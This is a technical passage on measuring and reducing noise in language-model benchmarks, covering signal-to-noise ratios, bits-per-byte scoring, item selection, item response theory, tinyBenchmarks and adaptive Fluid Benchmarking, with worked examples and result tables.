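Monotonicity is a second way to compare the metrics, and it doesn't depend on the chance level. According to the caption of the study's main table, it is higher for continuous metrics on all benchmarks. In the table, however, it falls from 0.37 to 0.29 on AGIEval and from 0.74 to 0.30 on GSM8k, and stays at 0.99 on HellaSwag. It rises on the other benchmarks, most of all on COPA, from 0.56 to 0.90, and HumanEval, from 0.79 to 0.98. These two benchmarks are small, so it makes sense that a finer scale would help.

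### Signal as the spread between models

A developer wants a benchmark that separates good models from bad ones, and a mean score does not show whether it can. Heineman and colleagues therefore define signal as the largest difference between any two models trained with similar computing power, and noise as the variation among the last checkpoints of a run:

$$\text{signal-to-noise ratio} = \frac{\max_{j,k}|m_j - m_k| \,/\, \bar{m}}{\text{SD(final checkpoints)} \,/\, \bar{c}}$$

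Here *m* stands for the models' final scores, m̄ is their average, and c̄ is the average of the checkpoints' scores. The two averages are usually close enough to nearly cancel, so points that every model gets by guessing no longer inflate the result. The ten seeds could not have provided this kind of signal, because they all shared one recipe.

The researchers checked their ratio against a practical outcome, decision accuracy. This is the share of pairs of data mixes that rank in the same order with small and large models. Suppose small models trained on mixes A, B and C score 30, 32 and 31, and large models trained on the same mixes score 50, 56 and 57. A ranks below B and C at both sizes, but the order of B and C is reversed, so decision accuracy is two out of three, or 67%. Random choices would give 50% on average.

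In a comparison of 25 data mixes (300 pairs), benchmarks with a higher signal-to-noise ratio tended to have higher decision accuracy (R² = 0.63). Signal alone and noise alone predicted decision accuracy poorly, and Heineman and colleagues say that the noise of a single model is not enough to predict it. The correlation gives this ratio a justification that the mean-based version lacks.

They then replaced each benchmark's usual metric with bits-per-byte, the negative log-likelihood of the correct answer divided by its length in bytes. For multiple-choice questions, this in effect combines both of the Meta study's remedies, because it scores the answer's text on a continuous scale. The ratios below are for models with a billion weights. Decision accuracy is for using models with 150 million weights to predict the ranking of those larger models.

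| Benchmark | Ratio, usual metric | Ratio, bits-per-byte | Decision accuracy, usual metric | Decision accuracy, bits-per-byte |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 9.8 | 35.9 | 89.0% | 92.0% |
| HellaSwag | 11.8 | 14.9 | 74.3% | 95.3% |
| ARC-C | 6.6 | 44.8 | 83.3% | 95.0% |
| GSM8K | 1.2 | 7.0 | 46.0% | 76.7% |
| HumanEval | 6.1 | 25.1 | 74.3% | 95.7% |
| PIQA | 4.2 | 8.8 | 73.3% | 72.7% |

Decision accuracy improved on 27 of the 30 benchmarks, but a much higher signal-to-noise ratio didn't always lead to much better decisions. On MMLU the ratio more than tripled, yet the small models ranked only nine more of the 300 pairs correctly. The gain on GSM8K was ten times as large because ranking by accuracy had been no better than chance there.

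This is much stronger evidence for continuous metrics than the Meta study's ratio. However, the formula for decision accuracy applies the same metric to the small and large models, so the GSM8K result shows only that bits-per-byte in a small model predicts bits-per-byte in a larger one. It doesn't show whether the winning data mix will lead to more solved problems. The larger models had only a billion weights, so their results could hardly have shown that.

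Bits-per-byte also does not account for the wrong answers. A model that becomes more fluent in scientific prose may assign a higher probability to every option, including the false ones. One winning team in the competition that TII describes addressed this by subtracting the average log-probability of the incorrect answers from the log-probability of the correct one. The team also noted that a continuous score can vary more between checkpoints than accuracy, because it changes even when the model's answers stay the same.

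### Averaging checkpoints

Heineman and colleagues also tested averaging the scores of the last several checkpoints instead of scoring only the final one, a method that works with any metric. Using it for both the small and the large models raised decision accuracy on the 30-benchmark average from 68.9% to 71.3%. The test already used bits-per-byte, so this gain came on top of the change in metric.

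Individual benchmarks usually gained less. HellaSwag rose from 92.4% to 94.0% and MMLU from 91.5% to 91.6%, while SocialIQA fell from 79.9% to 79.0%. Averaging checkpoints needs no extra training, so even a small gain may be worth having. But averaging cannot correct for an unlucky seed, because all the checkpoints share its effect.

### How recent projects choose their evaluations

Some developers now select evaluations this way. *FineWeb2* (2025), which describes a method for preparing web text in many languages as training data, uses the cloze format because models choose answer letters at random early in training. It selects benchmarks for each test language by four criteria: monotonicity, signal-to-noise ratio, scores above random guessing, and a consistent ordering of models. The third adds a check that the Meta study's signal-to-noise ratio does not include.

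*Olmo 3* goes further and adopts the method of Heineman and colleagues, who come mostly from the same institute. Its developers computed signal-to-noise ratios from the last 50 checkpoints of an earlier 13B model and from ten outside models trained with similar computing power. They then replaced 1,000-item samples with full benchmarks where they could. They dropped BoolQ because models kept switching between mostly "yes" and mostly "no" answers. They also removed CruxEval, a noisy programming benchmark, from the average but still tracked it separately.

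They built a separate set of evaluations for small models, scored in bits-per-byte, and used it to choose the training data. They trained many models with 30 million weights on different mixes, fitted a formula that predicts bits-per-byte on each task from the proportions of the mix, and searched for the mix with the lowest predicted average. The final mix contained about 6 trillion tokens. In their tests it gave better benchmark results than the natural proportions of the sources. This shows that choosing a mix helped, but not that using bits-per-byte to choose it worked better than using accuracy would have.

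## Can better-chosen questions reduce the noise?

A developer can keep only the items that best distinguish between models, as designers of exams for people do, instead of rewording or rescoring every item. Madaan and colleagues tested two methods from human testing, item analysis and item response theory, and advised against using either to reduce noise.

### Items that separate models

Item analysis describes each item with two numbers. Item difficulty is the models' average score on the item, so despite the name, a high value means an easy item. Item discrimination is the correlation between models' results on the item and their overall scores. The table shows four invented items and six invented models, whose overall scores on a long benchmark are 30%, 40%, 50%, 60%, 70% and 80%.

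| Item | Results, weakest to strongest model | Difficulty | Discrimination, all six | Weakest three | Strongest three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 1 1 1 1 1 | 0.83 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 0 0 1 1 1 | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 0 0 0 0 1 | 0.17 | 0.65 | 0 | 0.87 |
| 4 | 1 1 0 1 0 0 | 0.50 | −0.68 | −0.87 | −0.87 |

Item 2 has the highest discrimination overall but cannot rank the models within either half. Item 1 is useful only among the weak models and item 3 only among the strong ones. The weaker models do better on item 4, perhaps because the answer key is wrong.

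Madaan and colleagues computed each item's discrimination on 56 of 70 models and again on the other 14. When they picked the 14 at random, items that discriminated well in one group tended to discriminate well in the other. When the 14 were the best models, such as Llama 3 70B and DBRX, items that discriminated well among the weaker models often did not do so among the best. Some items were like item 3, which every weaker model failed, and others were like item 1, which every strong model solved. A developer who selects items using existing models may therefore discard the ones that would distinguish between the next generation of models.

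The researchers then removed up to 20% of the items, starting with those that discriminated least among the weaker models, and rescored the 14 strongest models. The standard error fell slightly and monotonicity in the ten seed runs rose slightly, but the average score drifted, which could make models look more capable than they are. The same test with the random split brought little or no benefit.

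The lower standard error is a by-product of this drift. Removing items normally raises the standard error, so it can fall only if the score moves away from 50%. Suppose a model gets 800 of 1,000 items right, and the developer removes 200 items, 120 of which the model got wrong. Its score rises from 80% to 90% and its standard error falls from 1.26 to 1.06 points, but this doesn't show that the remaining items are better for comparing models. The small gain in monotonicity is the more meaningful result.

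The paper shows nine items with strongly negative discrimination. In one from HellaSwag, a weightlifter raises a barbell to her chest, and three of the four endings have her lift it over her head. That item looks ambiguous. A GSM8k problem about a vet's bill is sound, yet the models averaged only 6% on it. The researchers found no clear pattern in such items except on HellaSwag, where these items tended to have short prompts.

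### Selecting whole subtasks

Heineman and colleagues had more success with groups of items. They computed the signal-to-noise ratio (the spread between models relative to the variation between checkpoints) for each of MMLU's 57 subjects, then added subjects one at a time, best first. Together, the best 16 had a higher ratio than all 57 and raised decision accuracy by 2.6 percentage points, so rankings from small models were correct for about eight more of the 300 pairs of data mixes. On AutoBencher, a machine-generated benchmark, decision accuracy was 5 points higher with six subtasks than with the full set.

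Sixteen subjects of average size contain about 3,900 items, so the benchmark is still large after this selection. If the study used the same models to choose the subjects and to test the choice, some of the gain may be luck that would not recur with other models.

Heineman and colleagues suggest that faulty questions may explain some of the low ratios. Of the 20 MMLU subjects with errors in at least 5% of items, ten were among the 20 with the lowest ratios. About seven would fall there by chance, so the overlap is only weak support.

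### How tinyBenchmarks picks 100 items

Item response theory (IRT) is a family of statistical models that jointly estimate test-takers' ability and the properties of each test item. Maia Polo, Weber and colleagues (2024) used it in *tinyBenchmarks* to shrink benchmarks. They wanted to reduce computing time, because evaluating a single model on HELM, a large collection of tests, can take more than 4,000 GPU-hours.

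They began with published results, including those of 395 models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking. They fitted an IRT model to part of these results and kept the remaining models for testing. In the fitted model, the probability that language model *l* answers item *i* correctly is

$$P(Y_{il}=1) = \frac{1}{1+\exp(-\alpha_i^\top\theta_l+\beta_i)}$$

Here θ stands for the model's abilities, α for how much the item depends on each ability, and β for how hard the item is at a given level of ability. If there is only one ability and an item has α = 2 and β = 1, a model with ability 0 has a 27% chance of success and a model with ability 1 has a 73% chance. The appendix of the Meta study misprints the formula as 1/(−αθ + β), without the exponential, which would give the second model a probability of −1.

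The next step is to group items with similar values of α and β into 100 clusters and keep the item closest to the centre of each. Each kept item gets a weight equal to its cluster's share of the benchmark, so an item whose cluster contains 300 of HellaSwag's 10,042 items counts for about 3% of the score.

To test a new model, the evaluator runs it on the 100 items and adds up the weights of those it gets right. Madaan and colleagues call this score IRT. A second version, IRT++, also estimates the model's ability from its 100 answers, predicts its results on the remaining items, and combines the prediction with the weighted score. With IRT++, Maia Polo and colleagues estimated MMLU scores to within about 2 points on average, using 100 items instead of 14,000.

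### What happened to the seed variance

Madaan and colleagues applied the published 100-item sets to their own models. The first three columns of results below come from the ten seed runs. The last two give the share of model pairs that the small set and the full benchmark ranked in opposite orders.

| Benchmark and method | Mean score | Seed variance | Monotonicity | Pairs reversed, 70 models | Pairs reversed, best 14 |
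|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-C, full | 39.71 | 0.80 | 0.88 | – | – |
| ARC-C, IRT | 46.21 | 1.80 | 0.64 | 12% | 4% |
| ARC-C, IRT++ | 42.32 | 1.86 | 0.63 | 10% | 5% |
| GSM8k, full | 4.10 | 0.41 | 0.74 | – | – |
| GSM8k, IRT | 3.21 | 1.16 | 0.32 | 5% | 11% |
| GSM8k, IRT++ | 4.62 | 1.49 | 0.30 | 5% | 11% |
| HellaSwag, full | 70.08 | 0.21 | 0.99 | – | – |
| HellaSwag, IRT | 71.80 | 2.06 | 0.84 | 6% | 15% |
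| HellaSwag, IRT++ | 68.81 | 2.42 | 0.80 | 10% | 31% |

On all three benchmarks, IRT++ came closer to the full score than IRT did but varied more between seeds. It is therefore better for estimating one model's score and worse for comparing two training recipes. On HellaSwag, the seed threshold for two single runs rises from 0.58 points on the full benchmark to 5.7 with IRT. A developer would need about 96 times as many training runs to recover the original precision. Using fewer questions also saves little computing in a study like this one, where scoring took less than 4% as much computing as training.

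Madaan and colleagues suggest that the method may work less well on stronger models, because pairs among the best 14 changed order more often. This was true on GSM8k and HellaSwag, but on ARC-C a smaller share of pairs changed order. Fourteen models form only 91 pairs, and any noisy test can easily reverse the order of good models with similar scores.

### Is IRT to blame, or the 100 items?

A benchmark with fewer items is noisier however the developer chooses them. If chance affected each item independently, the standard deviation would grow with the square root of the reduction in size. Cutting HellaSwag from 10,042 items to 100 would then raise the seed variance, which is reported as a standard deviation, about tenfold from 0.21 to 2.1, and the observed figure with IRT was 2.06. The same calculation gives 2.7 for ARC-C, where the observed figure was 1.80, and 1.5 for GSM8k, where it was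 1.16.

The paper does not include these predictions. It compares the 100 selected items with the full benchmark, not with 100 random items. The predictions are also rough, because part of the seed variance is a shift shared by many items, which does not grow when the test gets shorter, and because unequal weights add noise. Still, using fewer items is enough to explain the whole increase in noise with plain IRT. IRT++ was noisier than plain IRT on all three benchmarks, so the estimator itself probably adds some noise.

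Randomly chosen questions are generally a hard baseline to beat. *Are We Testing Too Much?* (Ling, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 119 papers on shrinking benchmarks and concluded that random sampling can compete with more complex methods, especially when new models are much stronger than those used to choose the questions. *Random Is Almost Enough?* (2026) also finds that random subsets often work well but give unstable results.

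Better statistics can improve the estimate of the full score. In *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression*, Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao (2026) kept the items that tinyBenchmarks selects but predicted the full score with a form of regression, which reduced the error. Choosing items that were informative about the total score without duplicating one another improved the results further in most settings. They tested how well a small set of items reproduces scores and rankings across different models, so it is unclear whether such a set would also reduce the variation between seeds of one recipe.

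### Choosing different items for each model

In *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025) respond to the Meta study's section "The false promise of item response theory for LLMs" with a passage headed "The False False Promise of Item Response Theory". They argue that the problem is giving every model the same small set of items. Their method, Fluid Benchmarking, works like a computerized exam that gets harder after a right answer and easier after a wrong one.

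It uses a simpler IRT model with one ability θ per language model. Each item has a discrimination *a* and a difficulty *b*, and here a high *b* means a hard item:

$$p = \frac{1}{1+\exp(-a(\theta-b))}$$

Once the item values are known, the evaluator finds the θ that best fits a new model's right and wrong answers and uses it in place of the percentage correct. Items with high discrimination count more toward this estimate. Because the estimate also accounts for item difficulty, models that answered different items can be compared on the same scale.

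To choose the next item, the evaluator computes its Fisher information, which measures how much an answer would narrow down the estimate of ability:

$$I = a^2\,p\,(1-p)$$

For an item with *a* = 2, the information is 1 if the model has a 50% chance of success but only 0.19 if it has a 95% chance. About five of the easy items therefore provide as much information as one well-matched item. After each answer, the evaluator updates the estimate of θ and picks the unused item with the most information at that estimate, stopping after a set number of items.

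Hofmann and colleagues fitted the item values on 102 pretrained models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, separately for each of six benchmarks. They then tested the method on checkpoints from six other training runs, of models with 2.8 to 65 billion weights. They measured how much the score *x* jumped between successive checkpoints, relative to its overall change during training:

$$\text{total variation} = \frac{n}{n-1}\times\frac{\sum_{t=1}^{n-1}|x_{t+1}-x_t|}{|x_n-x_1|}$$

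The first factor is close to 1 when there are many checkpoints. Without it, scores of 30, 34, 32 and 40 give (4 + 2 + 8)/10 = 1.4, while a steady rise from 30 to 40 gives 1. The table shows averages over all models and benchmarks. Monotonicity here is a Spearman rank correlation, so its values are not directly comparable with those in the Meta study.

| Method | Items | Total variation (lower is better) | Monotonicity |
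|---|---|---|---|
| tinyBenchmarks | 100 | 30.5 | 0.69 |
| Random items, percentage correct | 100 | 19.8 | 0.64 |
| Random items, IRT ability | 100 | 17.8 | 0.71 |
| Fluid Benchmarking | 100 | 6.1 | 0.85 |
| Full benchmark, percentage correct | all | 23.8 | 0.85 |

Hofmann and colleagues confirm that a fixed IRT subset can make scores less steady, and they add the comparison with random items that the Meta study lacked. They reject the Meta study's broader conclusion about IRT, because choosing items for each checkpoint cut the variation to less than a third of that with random items. Most of this reduction came from choosing items adaptively, since scoring random items with IRT made little difference.

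The size of the gain is less certain. The full benchmark scored worse on total variation than 100 random items did, so total variation does not measure only noise. The problem is probably its denominator, which gives a very high value to any run that ends near its starting score, however small its jumps are. With random items, MMLU averaged 49.7 and HellaSwag 3.8, so MMLU accounts for over two-fifths of the overall figure. On HellaSwag, Fluid Benchmarking lowered the variation only from 3.8 to 2.0. Monotonicity avoids this problem, and by that measure 100 adaptive items did as well as the full benchmark, which is a strong result for so short a test.

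The method also tended to avoid mislabelled questions. On MMLU, a set of 100 random items contained 0.75 mislabelled items on average, compared with 0.01 for an adaptive set. Mislabelled items often have low discrimination, so the information formula rarely selects them. This is better evidence for using item discrimination than the Meta study's attempt to prune items, although the two tests used different models and scoring.

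### Limits of adaptive testing

Hofmann and colleagues measured variation between the checkpoints of a run, not between runs with different seeds. Heineman and colleagues found that the two kinds of variation are closely related across benchmarks, so a similar reduction in noise between seeds is plausible. But they studied ordinary benchmark scores, and a lucky or unlucky seed could shift a model's estimated ability just as it shifts its percentage correct. Applying Fluid Benchmarking to several runs of one recipe would test this directly.

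Adaptive testing, at least in its simple form, also loses the paired comparison, because two models no longer answer all the same items. Ling and colleagues add that choosing items one after another takes longer than running them together, and that different test paths make results harder to reproduce. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) describes the opposite trade-off for a fixed subset, where every model answers the same items but some of those items reveal little about certain models.

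An ability score can also hide a real decline. When Hofmann and colleagues fitted one IRT model to all six benchmarks together, the language model Amber's estimated ability rose on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, even though its accuracy on that test fell during training. The combined IRT model gave most weight to the items that followed the general trend. Fitting each benchmark separately avoided the error, but developers should still check ability scores against ordinary accuracy.

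The item values go out of date as models improve. If none of the 102 models solved an item, the fit cannot estimate how hard it is, and all such items get the same maximum difficulty. A much stronger model would quickly reach these items, and the test could no longer measure its ability precisely. Hofmann and colleagues therefore recommend refitting regularly, as Maia Polo and colleagues did for tinyBenchmarks. Outdated values matter less for small pretraining ablations, where the new models are often weaker than those already on the leaderboard. *Item Response Scaling Laws* (2026) applies the approach to pretraining and finds that ability rises roughly linearly with the logarithm of training compute.

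Wang objects that when prediction noise is high, meaning a model may answer the same item differently on another attempt, a few items cannot give a reliable signal, and a developer cannot reliably blame particular items for the noise. In the IRT formula, results that depend heavily on chance appear as low discrimination. An item with *a* = 0.5 provides at most 0.06 units of information, compared with 1 for an item with *a* = 2, so it takes 16 low-discrimination items to match one high-discrimination item. Adaptive selection works well only if the benchmark contains enough items with high discrimination at the model's level.
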